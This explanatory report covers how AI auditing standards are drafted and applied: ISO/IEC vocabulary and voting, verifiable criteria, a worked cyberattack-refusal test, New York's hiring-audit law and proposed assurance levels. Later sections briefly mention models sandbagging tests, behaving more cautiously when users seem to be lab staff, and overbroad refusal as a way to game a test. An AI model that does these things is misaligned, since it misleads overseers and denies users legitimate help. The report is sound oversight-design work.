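# Auditing standards for AI systems: how they are drafted, what other industries show, and the risk of lock-in

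## What an auditing standard is and who writes one

An auditing standard is a document that sets out who may carry out an audit, which criteria the auditor applies, what evidence counts and how the auditor reports the result. Accountants and testing laboratories have worked under such standards for decades. As of December 2026, there is no agreed text on what an AI audit must contain, although demand for audits already exists. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

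Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that, as a result, two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour, and customers and regulators would not know how far to trust either. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules, but the point holds regardless.

### Audit, evaluation, verification, certification, accreditation

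Most of the vocabulary comes from outside AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a common dictionary, *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The term covers testing, auditing, certification and accreditation, and can apply to a product, process, person, organisation or claim.

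To see the differences, suppose a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) claims its model refuses to help with cyberattacks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation running it. For example, an evaluator might send a model a thousand requests for help with an attack and find that it refuses 970 of them (the figures are invented). Whether 97% is good enough is a separate question, as is whether the requests resemble what a real attacker would type. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the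 assessor has in mind.

Suppose the developer publishes the 97% figure, and an outsider obtains the logs, reruns the test and confirms it. This is verification, which means checking with objective evidence that a claim is true. ISO/IEC use the word for claims about things that have already happened, and use "validation" for confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. The distinction matters for AI because an outsider can verify that the model refused 970 requests in March, but no log can prove the claim "Our model refuses to help with cyberattacks", which covers every future request. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more loosely, for confirming any specific claim, commitment or property, so readers of AI documents should check which sense the writer intends.

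An audit adds criteria, which are the individual requirements the auditor checks the evidence against. They have to be set before the work starts so that the auditor knows what evidence to collect. For the cyberattack claim, the criteria might be that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of requests the developer has never seen, that the same safeguard covers every customer, and that a named executive signs off each exception. The auditor reads logs, contracts and approval records, interviews staff, and reports on each criterion. A model that refuses 97% of the requests can still fail the audit if it doesn't meet the other criteria. For example, Brundage and colleagues point out that developers sometimes give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails, which no test of the public product would reveal.

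The ISO/IEC definition of an audit does not specify who does the auditing. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that a product team examining its own work is better described as doing "evaluation" or "assurance". On that stricter usage, an audit is a systematic examination in which a party outside the audited team compares evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. That party can be another team in the same company. In a third-party audit, the auditing organisation must also be independent of the developer and have no interest in the product as a user. A customer who inspects a supplier is a second party. A consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, so hiring an outside firm does not by itself make an audit third-party.

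If the findings hold up on review, an independent body can certify the model or the company by issuing a certificate, a written statement that it meets the requirements. The same statement signed by the developer is only a declaration. A certificate covers a defined scope and carries no legal guarantee by itself, and the body that issued it can suspend or withdraw it. To keep the certificate valid, the body repeats its checks at intervals, which the dictionary calls surveillance. A yearly visit may be enough for most products, but AI systems change with updates to the model and the software around it, and with changes in users' habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

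In accreditation, a higher body examines the auditor that issued the certificate and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of work. The accreditation body does not test the model's behavior, such as whether it refuses requests.

### Three kinds of standard

A company that announces an audit "to a recognised standard" could have any of three quite different documents in mind.

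| The standard governs | Example outside AI | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The thing audited | ISO 9001, on how an organisation manages quality | AIUC-1, on AI agents |
| How to audit | ISO 19011, guidelines for auditing management systems | Proposals only, such as that of Brundage and colleagues |
| The auditor | ISO/IEC 17025, on the competence of testing laboratories | ISO/IEC 42006, on bodies that certify AI management systems |

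The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) separates ISO's management-system standards, which ordinary organisations follow, from the 17000 series, which applies to organisations that test, inspect, certify and accredit. The series has a document for each activity. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a set of training slides from an accreditation body, lists 17025 for testing, 17065 for product certification, 17021-1 for management-system certification and 17011 for accreditation.

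Confusing the three leads people to trust the wrong thing. A highly competent auditor can apply weak criteria, and demanding criteria achieve little if the auditor only reads two policy documents. The familiar ISO 9001 is a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation plans, documents and reviews its work but sets no performance level for the product. Under a similar standard for the cyberattack claim, the developer would need a procedure for testing refusals and a record of acting on the results. It could in principle comply even if its model refused only 40% of the requests, provided it had set a target, measured the shortfall and begun to correct it. That is a defect if readers take the certificate to mean that the model reliably refuses such requests, but not if they understand that it covers only the developer's procedures.

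AI has the least in the middle row, standards for how companies should work with outside assessors, which Brundage and colleagues call "nascent". Developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out of it. Auditing also needs the top row, a meaningful set of safety and security standards for the auditor to apply, as Brundage and colleagues point out in the same proposal, and good auditors cannot make up for the lack of one.

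### Who writes standards

ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies that work together on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* lists 35 participating national bodies, 65 observer countries and more than 4,500 experts, who with their predecessors have produced over 3,200 standards. The subcommittee for AI, SC 42, was created in 2017, and ISO lists ANSI as its secretariat. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so any certificate held by a company that calls itself "certified by ISO" comes from another organization. ISO also forbids companies to use its logo in connection with certification.

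In Europe the corresponding bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. They write standards, some at the request of the European Commission, and also adopt international ones. The catalogue title of iTeh's *SIST EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020* shows one such adoption. ISO and IEC wrote the dictionary, EN marks its adoption as a European standard, and SIST is the Slovenian national body that then adopted it. One committee's wording can thus become a national standard in dozens of countries without anyone redrafting it.

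Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, write its documents and revise them after public comment, with no vote among countries. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes state lawmakers using it as a baseline for binding rules.

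Professional bodies write standards for their own members. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed SOC 2, an examination in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as data security. Desai recounts that the AICPA recently joined with AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company, to pair SOC 2 with AIUC-1 certification, which involves technical tests of AI agents and a retest every quarter. Accountants have long examined controls, but in this case their profession took its AI content from a private company.

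Finally, firms in one industry can set up a body themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September 2026 that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages regulate themselves. Such a consortium can move fast because only a handful of companies have to agree, rather than 35 countries, but the companies that write the standard also have to meet it.

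Much of what ends up in a formal standard is first developed outside these bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to help developers establish practices which "could later inform formal technical standards", and that it does not seek to impose requirements.

### Consensus, and who sits at the table

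ISO and IEC work by consensus, by which they mean general agreement with no sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. Consensus does not require unanimity. A committee draft circulates among the members of the technical committee until they reach consensus. The text then goes out as a draft international standard and afterwards as a final draft, and each needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, as ISO (2026) describes in its August bulletin.

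The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) gives the rule more exactly. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote (the countries that have committed themselves to the committee's work) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each country has one vote. If thirty participating members vote and nobody else does, eight countries can stop the draft, because eight votes are 27% of the total. Votes from countries outside the committee cannot make up for too little support among participating members. If eleven of the thirty vote no and twenty outside countries vote yes, only 22% of the fifty votes are against, but the draft still fails because just 63% of the participating members are in favour.

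Most of the bargaining is over by that stage. A chair who needs to avoid sustained opposition has good reason to drop a contested number and keep the sentence around it, so "the model shall refuse 95%" will often become "the organisation shall test refusals". The procedure doesn't force this outcome. ISO and IEC have published many standards with numerical requirements, mostly for quantities that engineers already knew how to measure.

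Countries hold the votes, but the people who attend the meetings are experts nominated by national bodies. Many of them work for companies, consultancies, government agencies and universities. Other international organisations, governmental or not, can take part in liaison. Each national body first settles its position at home. In the United States, an advisory group administered by the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards does this for AI (ANSI, 2025).

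ISO does not pay these experts. Their employers cover salaries and travel, often for years, which favours large firms over small ones and civil-society groups. The standards bodies are funded partly by membership fees and partly by sales, so readers pay too. The reseller PECB lists *ISO/IEC 17000:2020*, which defines the vocabulary, at 150 dollars, marked down to 120. That is trivial for a developer but less so for a citizen who wants to know what a certificate means.

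### The chain of trust

Few people who rely on a certificate can judge the auditor who issued it, so another body usually audits the auditor. *Standards and Conformity Assessment*, Dougherty's slides for a US accreditation board, describes this arrangement, with a standard at each level. The certified organisation follows ISO 9001. A certification body audits it and must satisfy ISO/IEC 17021. An accreditation body assesses the certification body and must satisfy ISO/IEC 17011.

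Accreditation bodies have an association of their own. *Global ACI*, a page from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), records that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over this role from two older associations on 1 January 2026. Its members recognise one another's work, a principle that UKAS, the British accreditation body, sums up as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". With no final inspector above them, accreditation bodies send representatives to examine one another, a practice called peer assessment.

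An accreditation body can draw its authority from a government, from contracts or from market acceptance, according to ISO/IEC. The British government recognises UKAS as the sole national accreditation body, while in the United States several private bodies compete. A certifier does not always need accreditation. ISO advises buyers to check for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Accreditation becomes a firm requirement only when a law or a public purchaser refuses certificates from certifiers that lack it.

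For audits of frontier AI safety, the bodies that would oversee auditors are mostly still plans. Brundage and colleagues call for an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The proposed body would be a non-profit with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The Transparency Coalition reports that California has legislated for a register of AI auditors and Virginia is studying a licence. A register can identify the auditors, but to judge whether one of them competently audited the cyberattack claim, an accreditation body would need criteria that two assessors read the same way.

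## What makes an audit requirement verifiable

A requirement is verifiable if two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion on it. Accountants have long used a similar test, because clients ask them to examine many things besides financial statements, such as privacy controls or customer satisfaction. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a set of American rules for such work, an accountant may take on a job only if suitable criteria exist for it.

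Suitable criteria have four attributes: relevance to the subject, objectivity (freedom from bias), measurability (different people get reasonably consistent results) and completeness (no omitted factor would change the conclusion). The developer from the previous section, for example, claims that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. The share of such requests that the model refuses is relevant to that claim, and the size of the safety team is much less relevant. The test isn't objective if the developer picks requests it knows the model will refuse. It isn't measurable if graders have no rule for scoring partial answers, and it isn't complete if it leaves out a version with fewer guardrails that some customers get.

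The rules are strictest on measurability. If criteria are so vague that competent people could not ordinarily get "materially similar measurements", the accountant should turn the work down and may not offer a lighter review instead. The rules still allow for occasional disagreement between auditors, because many conclusions take professional judgment. Criteria from expert groups that invite public comment ordinarily count as suitable, but the accountant has to check criteria from a client or an industry association against the four attributes. Most criteria for frontier AI would need that check today.

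Two sets of criteria can both be suitable for the same subject. One company may measure customer satisfaction by resolved complaints and another by repeat purchases. So even if every AI auditor followed the accountants' rules, two developers could pass audits that measured different things.

### The parts of a requirement

A requirement that an auditor can mark as met or unmet has six parts: the claim, the object it covers (including the version), the evidence, the procedure for examining it, the pass condition, and the period for which the result holds. Published AI criteria often have only some of these.

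The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is among the more detailed auditing standards for AI. One control requires the developer to "validate, filter, modify or block, as necessary" harmful output, in line with the law and the developer's own policies. The guidelines direct the auditor to look for documentation, technical controls, metrics, and regular red-teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. But they don't set a limit on harmful outputs, so two auditors could agree on all of this evidence and still disagree on whether the developer passes.

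### Rewriting a vague requirement

Suppose a draft standard contains the sentence "The developer shall take appropriate measures against misuse." It covers every kind of misuse and safeguard, but an auditor can hardly fail anyone on it, because a developer with a two-page usage policy and one with a large anti-abuse team can both call their measures appropriate. Each step below adds one of the six parts, and each involves a tradeoff. The wording and numbers are invented.

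The first step is to state the claim: "The model shall give no meaningful help with cyberattacks." The requirement no longer covers fraud or biological weapons, which need requirements of their own. It also no longer covers safeguards outside the model, such as suspending the accounts of people who attempt attacks, so a developer that is good at catching attackers gets no credit for it.

Next, the drafter specifies what the auditor must test: "version 4.1, in each configuration that the developer offers to customers". But the requirement no longer covers older versions still in use, or models that only the developer's staff use. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can do harm even if it never goes on sale.

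The auditor's evidence is the model's responses to 300 requests drawn at random from a pool that the developer has never seen. Keeping the pool secret stops the developer from preparing for the test, but it also stops the public from judging whether the requests are realistic. The test does not cover any attack that nobody thought to put in the pool.

The auditor might send each request once, in a new conversation, and have two security specialists separately grade every response against a written rubric, with a third to settle disagreements. This makes the grades repeatable, but it doesn't test whether an attacker could succeed by rephrasing a request for an hour or splitting an attack into harmless-looking pieces. The specialists also have to pass a response they consider dangerous if their reason isn't in the rubric.

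A system passes if none of its responses gives meaningful help. A working exploit and a mildly useful hint now count the same. The word "appropriate" at least made it obvious that somebody had to decide how much risk is acceptable. The number reflects the same decision, but readers may take that choice for a technical matter.

Finally, the result holds for 90 days and lapses earlier if the developer changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. But a developer that finds a flaw in a safeguard on day ten must either fix it and lose its pass or put off the repair. The drafter could exempt repairs that only tighten a safeguard, but someone would then have to judge which repairs qualify.

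The full requirement now reads:

> No configuration of version 4.1 that the developer offers to customers shall give meaningful help with cyberattacks in response to any of 300 requests. The auditor shall draw the requests at random from a pool the developer has not seen and send each one once, in a new conversation. Two specialists shall grade each response separately against the published rubric, and a third shall settle disagreements. The result holds for 90 days, or until the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

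In the accountants' terms, the rewritten requirement is more measurable but less complete. An auditor can fail a developer for not meeting it, but a developer can also pass while being careless about everything it leaves out. That is a reason to keep the original sentence in the standard as a general duty alongside the test.

### How many clean tests are enough

The figure of 300 comes from a calculation. Suppose the model fails each request independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n requests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

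After 300 tests with no failures, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 1%. Showing that it is under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures for each configuration. If the standard allows one failure in n tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate under 1% takes about 475 tests.

A good model can fail such a test by bad luck. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the target, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 requests. Its developer will reasonably ask for a retest. But if retests are unlimited, a model with a true failure rate of 1%, which has only a 5% chance of passing any one run, has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 runs. The standard therefore has to set the number of attempts and require the auditor to report all of them.

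The larger problem is that the calculation assumes that requests are independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. Attackers violate both assumptions. Even an attacker who types requests at random can try many times, and at a failure rate of 1%, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attackers also read each refusal and change the wording. Once something works, they reuse it and share it, so one failure can turn into thousands.

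The test set can break the independence assumption too. If the 300 requests are 30 rewordings of each of ten basic attacks, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of an attack, the auditor has effectively run only ten tests. Ten tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is under about 26%.

A pool can also be unrepresentative. The Cloud Security Alliance lists attacks that use other languages, images, code or odd strings of characters. If the pool contains only plain English, an auditor learns nothing about those attacks from 30,000 clean results. More tests tighten the bound only for the pool, so an honest report would limit its claim to the pool. The standard could add a separate requirement to cover determined attackers, for example that five specialists each spend 40 hours looking for a reusable way around the safeguards and find none. That test is closer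 to the real threat but harder to repeat, since the outcome depends on which specialists are chosen.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. An organisation that follows it decides which of its AI activities the management system covers, and its top management adopts an AI policy. Staff then assess the risks and how each AI system could affect people and society, and decide how to treat what they find. The organisation has to audit itself, have management review the results, and correct faults. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, documentation over a system's life, information for users and relations with suppliers. The organisation may leave out a control if it justifies the omission in writing.

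Auditors can check nearly all of this. Two auditors will usually agree on whether an impact assessment exists, which system it covers, who approved it and when. But like ISO 9001, the standard sets no performance level for the product, and the organisation chooses its own threshold for acceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42006, which governs the certifiers, doesn't set a safety level either.

The standard is still useful for audits. Without an inventory of systems and a record of who approved what, the auditor in the worked example could not establish which configurations exist. The Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to collect ISO 42001 reports, where available, as evidence that a developer undergoes independent assessment. A certificate about procedures then becomes evidence in another audit, whose readers may never learn how little the certificate covered.

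### New York's hiring audits

New York City tried an exact metric instead. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have had the tool independently audited within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

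The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the selection rate as the share of a group that the tool moves forward, and the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the department's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 47.0/48.0, or 0.98. Auditors repeat this for race and ethnicity and for combinations such as Black women.

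Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In the department's example, only the ratio for Native American women is that low, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in that group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may also leave that ratio out, because the department's rule allows the exclusion of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason and the group's size and selection rate.

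Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In the department's second example, a tool that rates "culture fit", 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could keep using this tool because the law sets no minimum ratio. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the auditor can learn little about who gets an interview from a comparison at the median.

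Of the six parts, New York closely specified the procedure and the period of validity but left out the pass condition. It also let employers decide what the law covered. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer's use of a tool but not another's use of the same software.

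In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues measured the result five months after the law took effect. They randomly selected 391 employers from a list made up mainly of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask for corrections.

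The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have had no such tool, decided theirs was out of scope, or posted the report where the students didn't find it. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

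Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold low ratios. The city can fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a low ratio on their own website could help a plaintiff in a much more expensive discrimination case.

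In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the department's definition because the denominator is the highest rate of any group. The auditors differed mostly over which groups could serve as the comparison, so even with a one-line formula, competent auditors did not arrive at the same number.

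Other gaps mattered more. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing applicants had belonged to a single group, the true ratio could have been below 0.8 in 70% of cases. Gerchick and colleagues concede that this is unlikely. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. Some audits used invented applicants with scores from a random-number function, which gave no information about the tool. Reports often lacked a version number, so nobody could tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the applicants.

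The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. Part of the gap comes from the department's lack of effort, since it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The potential violations concerned audit quality, data and method, public posting and the independence of auditors, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts such audits. The city agreed to adopt ten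 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The evidence supports that explanation better than the idea that exact metrics don't work. The formula caused some confusion, but most of the problems came from the parts that the city left open. We don't know whether hiring became fairer, though one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

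### Precise rules and broad principles

Developers can game even a complete and exact requirement. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions, because those affected start trying to improve the measure itself. The easiest way to pass the 300-request test is to train a model that refuses anything to do with computer security, including a hospital technician's question about patching a server. The drafter can also require the model to answer 95% of legitimate security questions, but the developer can then optimize for that number too.

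Developers could also train on the test requests if they obtained them. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming, but the accountants' rules require that people who rely on a report can see the criteria. A workable compromise is to publish the requirement and the grading rubric but keep the test requests secret.

A requirement to take "appropriate measures" gives developers a reason to shop for a lenient auditor, although it sets no number for them to game. Suppose that each of five auditors has a 20% chance of reading the phrase generously enough to pass a weak developer. If their readings are independent, the developer has a 67% chance of finding at least one who will. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping. An exact pass condition also helps, because a lenient auditor would have to misreport a result rather than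 interpret the requirement generously. New York's law did not define pass and fail, and one auditor awarded passes using its own criteria. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool, though employers may not have published the failures.

A common proposal is to put the goal in a text that rarely changes and the practices in a document that is easier to revise. In the worked example, the standard would prohibit models from giving meaningful help with cyberattacks, and an annex would contain the pool, the rubric and the figure of 300. When attackers find a new method, only the annex would need to change. The Cloud Security Alliance already separates its short control statements from its longer auditing guidelines, neither of which sets a pass threshold, and tells auditors to adapt their procedures to current best practice.

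New York also used two layers. The law required a bias audit, and the department's rule defined the calculation and which tools counted. The department published two drafts of the rule and changed the definition of a covered tool along the way. Gerchick and colleagues report that industry lobbying shaped that definition, which later allowed many employers to decide that the law did not apply to them. The layer that is easier to revise is therefore also easier to weaken. If a committee cut the 300 requests in the annex to 30, the wording of the goal would stay the same, but a run with no failures would only support a failure rate under about 10%.

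## How much confidence an audit gives

Two auditors can apply the same precise requirement and still give readers very different grounds for trust. One might take the developer's word that version 4.1 is the model customers use, while the other checks. If both report a pass, readers can't tell which audit to rely on. Auditors can address this by stating an assurance level, which is the degree of confidence a conclusion deserves given their access and procedures.

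### Limited and reasonable assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines two levels of assurance for accountants who examine something other than past financial statements. For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to make the risk of approving a materially wrong claim acceptably low. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still add more than trivially to readers' confidence.

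The wording of the report shows which level applies. An accountant with reasonable assurance gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects," with a given law. With limited assurance, the accountant writes only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the entity has broken it. An accountant who had done very little work could truthfully write the same, so the IAASB expects limited-assurance reports to describe the work in more detail. These reports may also list procedures that the accountant did not perform.

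According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, accountants use the same threshold for a material error at both levels of assurance. The lower level gives less confidence because its samples are smaller and its tests are narrower.

The standard's definitions contain no percentages, but a hypothetical example shows how much the difference between reasonable and limited assurance can matter. Suppose one developer in five has a serious fault in its safeguards, and auditors never raise false alarms. If reasonable-assurance audits find 95% of these faults, about 1% of developers with a clean report still have a serious fault. If limited-assurance audits find 60%, the figure is about 9%.

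The IAASB warns that a larger quantity of evidence may not make up for poor quality, so more work does not always produce more confidence. It generally considers evidence more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the auditor observed it directly, or if someone wrote it down at the time. An auditor who collects many assurances from a developer's staff, for example, is still relying on the developer's word. If a company blocks a necessary procedure and no other evidence can replace it, the auditor may have to issue a disclaimer, which states that the auditor has reached no conclusion.

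### Four levels for AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The higher levels give auditors more access and cover more of the company. Wider coverage matters because an accurate finding about one system can give a false impression of the company as a whole. For example, a developer may protect its public service well but keep the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on poorly guarded servers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested.

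AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers a single system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, turn its safety filters on and off, and see a little internal information, such as an organisation chart and the company's statements about training. With this access, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor must trust the company about most other things and cannot detect deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This resembles an accountant's limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

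AAL-2, or moderate assurance, covers one or more systems and, more broadly, how the company works. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditor also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that customers get the model being audited. These steps can expose carelessness or cherry-picked test results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't lying, so would probably miss an undisclosed training run.

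An AAL-3, or high assurance, audit covers the whole company for several years. Auditors have full access to every model, can examine any decision, and monitor changes continuously. They can detect most concealment, partly through compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company had with the amount its known projects used. Suppose a company's chips could have run for 100 million hours in a quarter, but its records account for only 93 million. The chips may have been idle for the other 7 million hours, or the company may have used them to train an undisclosed model. The auditors still have to trust that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

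AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for situations where even that much trust is too risky. Brundage and colleagues drew on how arms control treaties are verified. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, keep tamper-evident logs, and check the chips themselves. They should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs by a well-funded company determined to cheat. Such audits could be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Even then, the auditors could miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

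| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

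Brundage and colleagues treat AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They wrote that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and their dates for both assume significant investment begins soon. They call the costs very uncertain. The audits they recommend for now can therefore catch a careless company, but a dishonest one would probably go undetected.

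### What each kind of access can support

An auditor who can only query a model needs just one success to prove that it can do something harmful. Proving that it can't is much harder, because the auditor may not have found the right wording, or the model may behave differently during an audit. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but they are a reason to test models under several user identities.

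An auditor with access to a version with fewer safeguards can estimate how much harm the system could do if the safeguards failed. Suppose version 4.1 refuses all 300 requests in the cyberattack test, but a version without safeguards produces 120 working attacks. The auditor then knows that the developer depends heavily on its safeguards. If the version without safeguards produces no working attacks, a failure of the safeguards matters much less. Neither result shows how often the safeguards fail in practice.

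An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. These checks make a conclusion such as "the model cannot do this" more credible, though still not certain.

Records show what the company did and how it reached its decisions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes several ways assessors can use them. An assessor can repeat a developer's test to look for mistakes in how the developer ran it, but this requires a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. An assessor with only the documentation can still judge whether the test measures the right thing, such as whether a hacking puzzle reflects the skills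 needed for a real attack. But they will miss errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

Interviews help the auditor check whether staff follow the written procedures. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents can do no more than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people. This is an overstatement, since an auditor can repeat a well-documented test without an interview, but someone does have to explain which of the million documents matter.

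Auditors often have to rely on what a company's staff tell them, which is still the company's own account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes an example in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and also sent the company an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. This is a reasonable use of company statements, but a dishonest company could have given the same answers.

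Some developers now offer much deeper access. METR's researchers can use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

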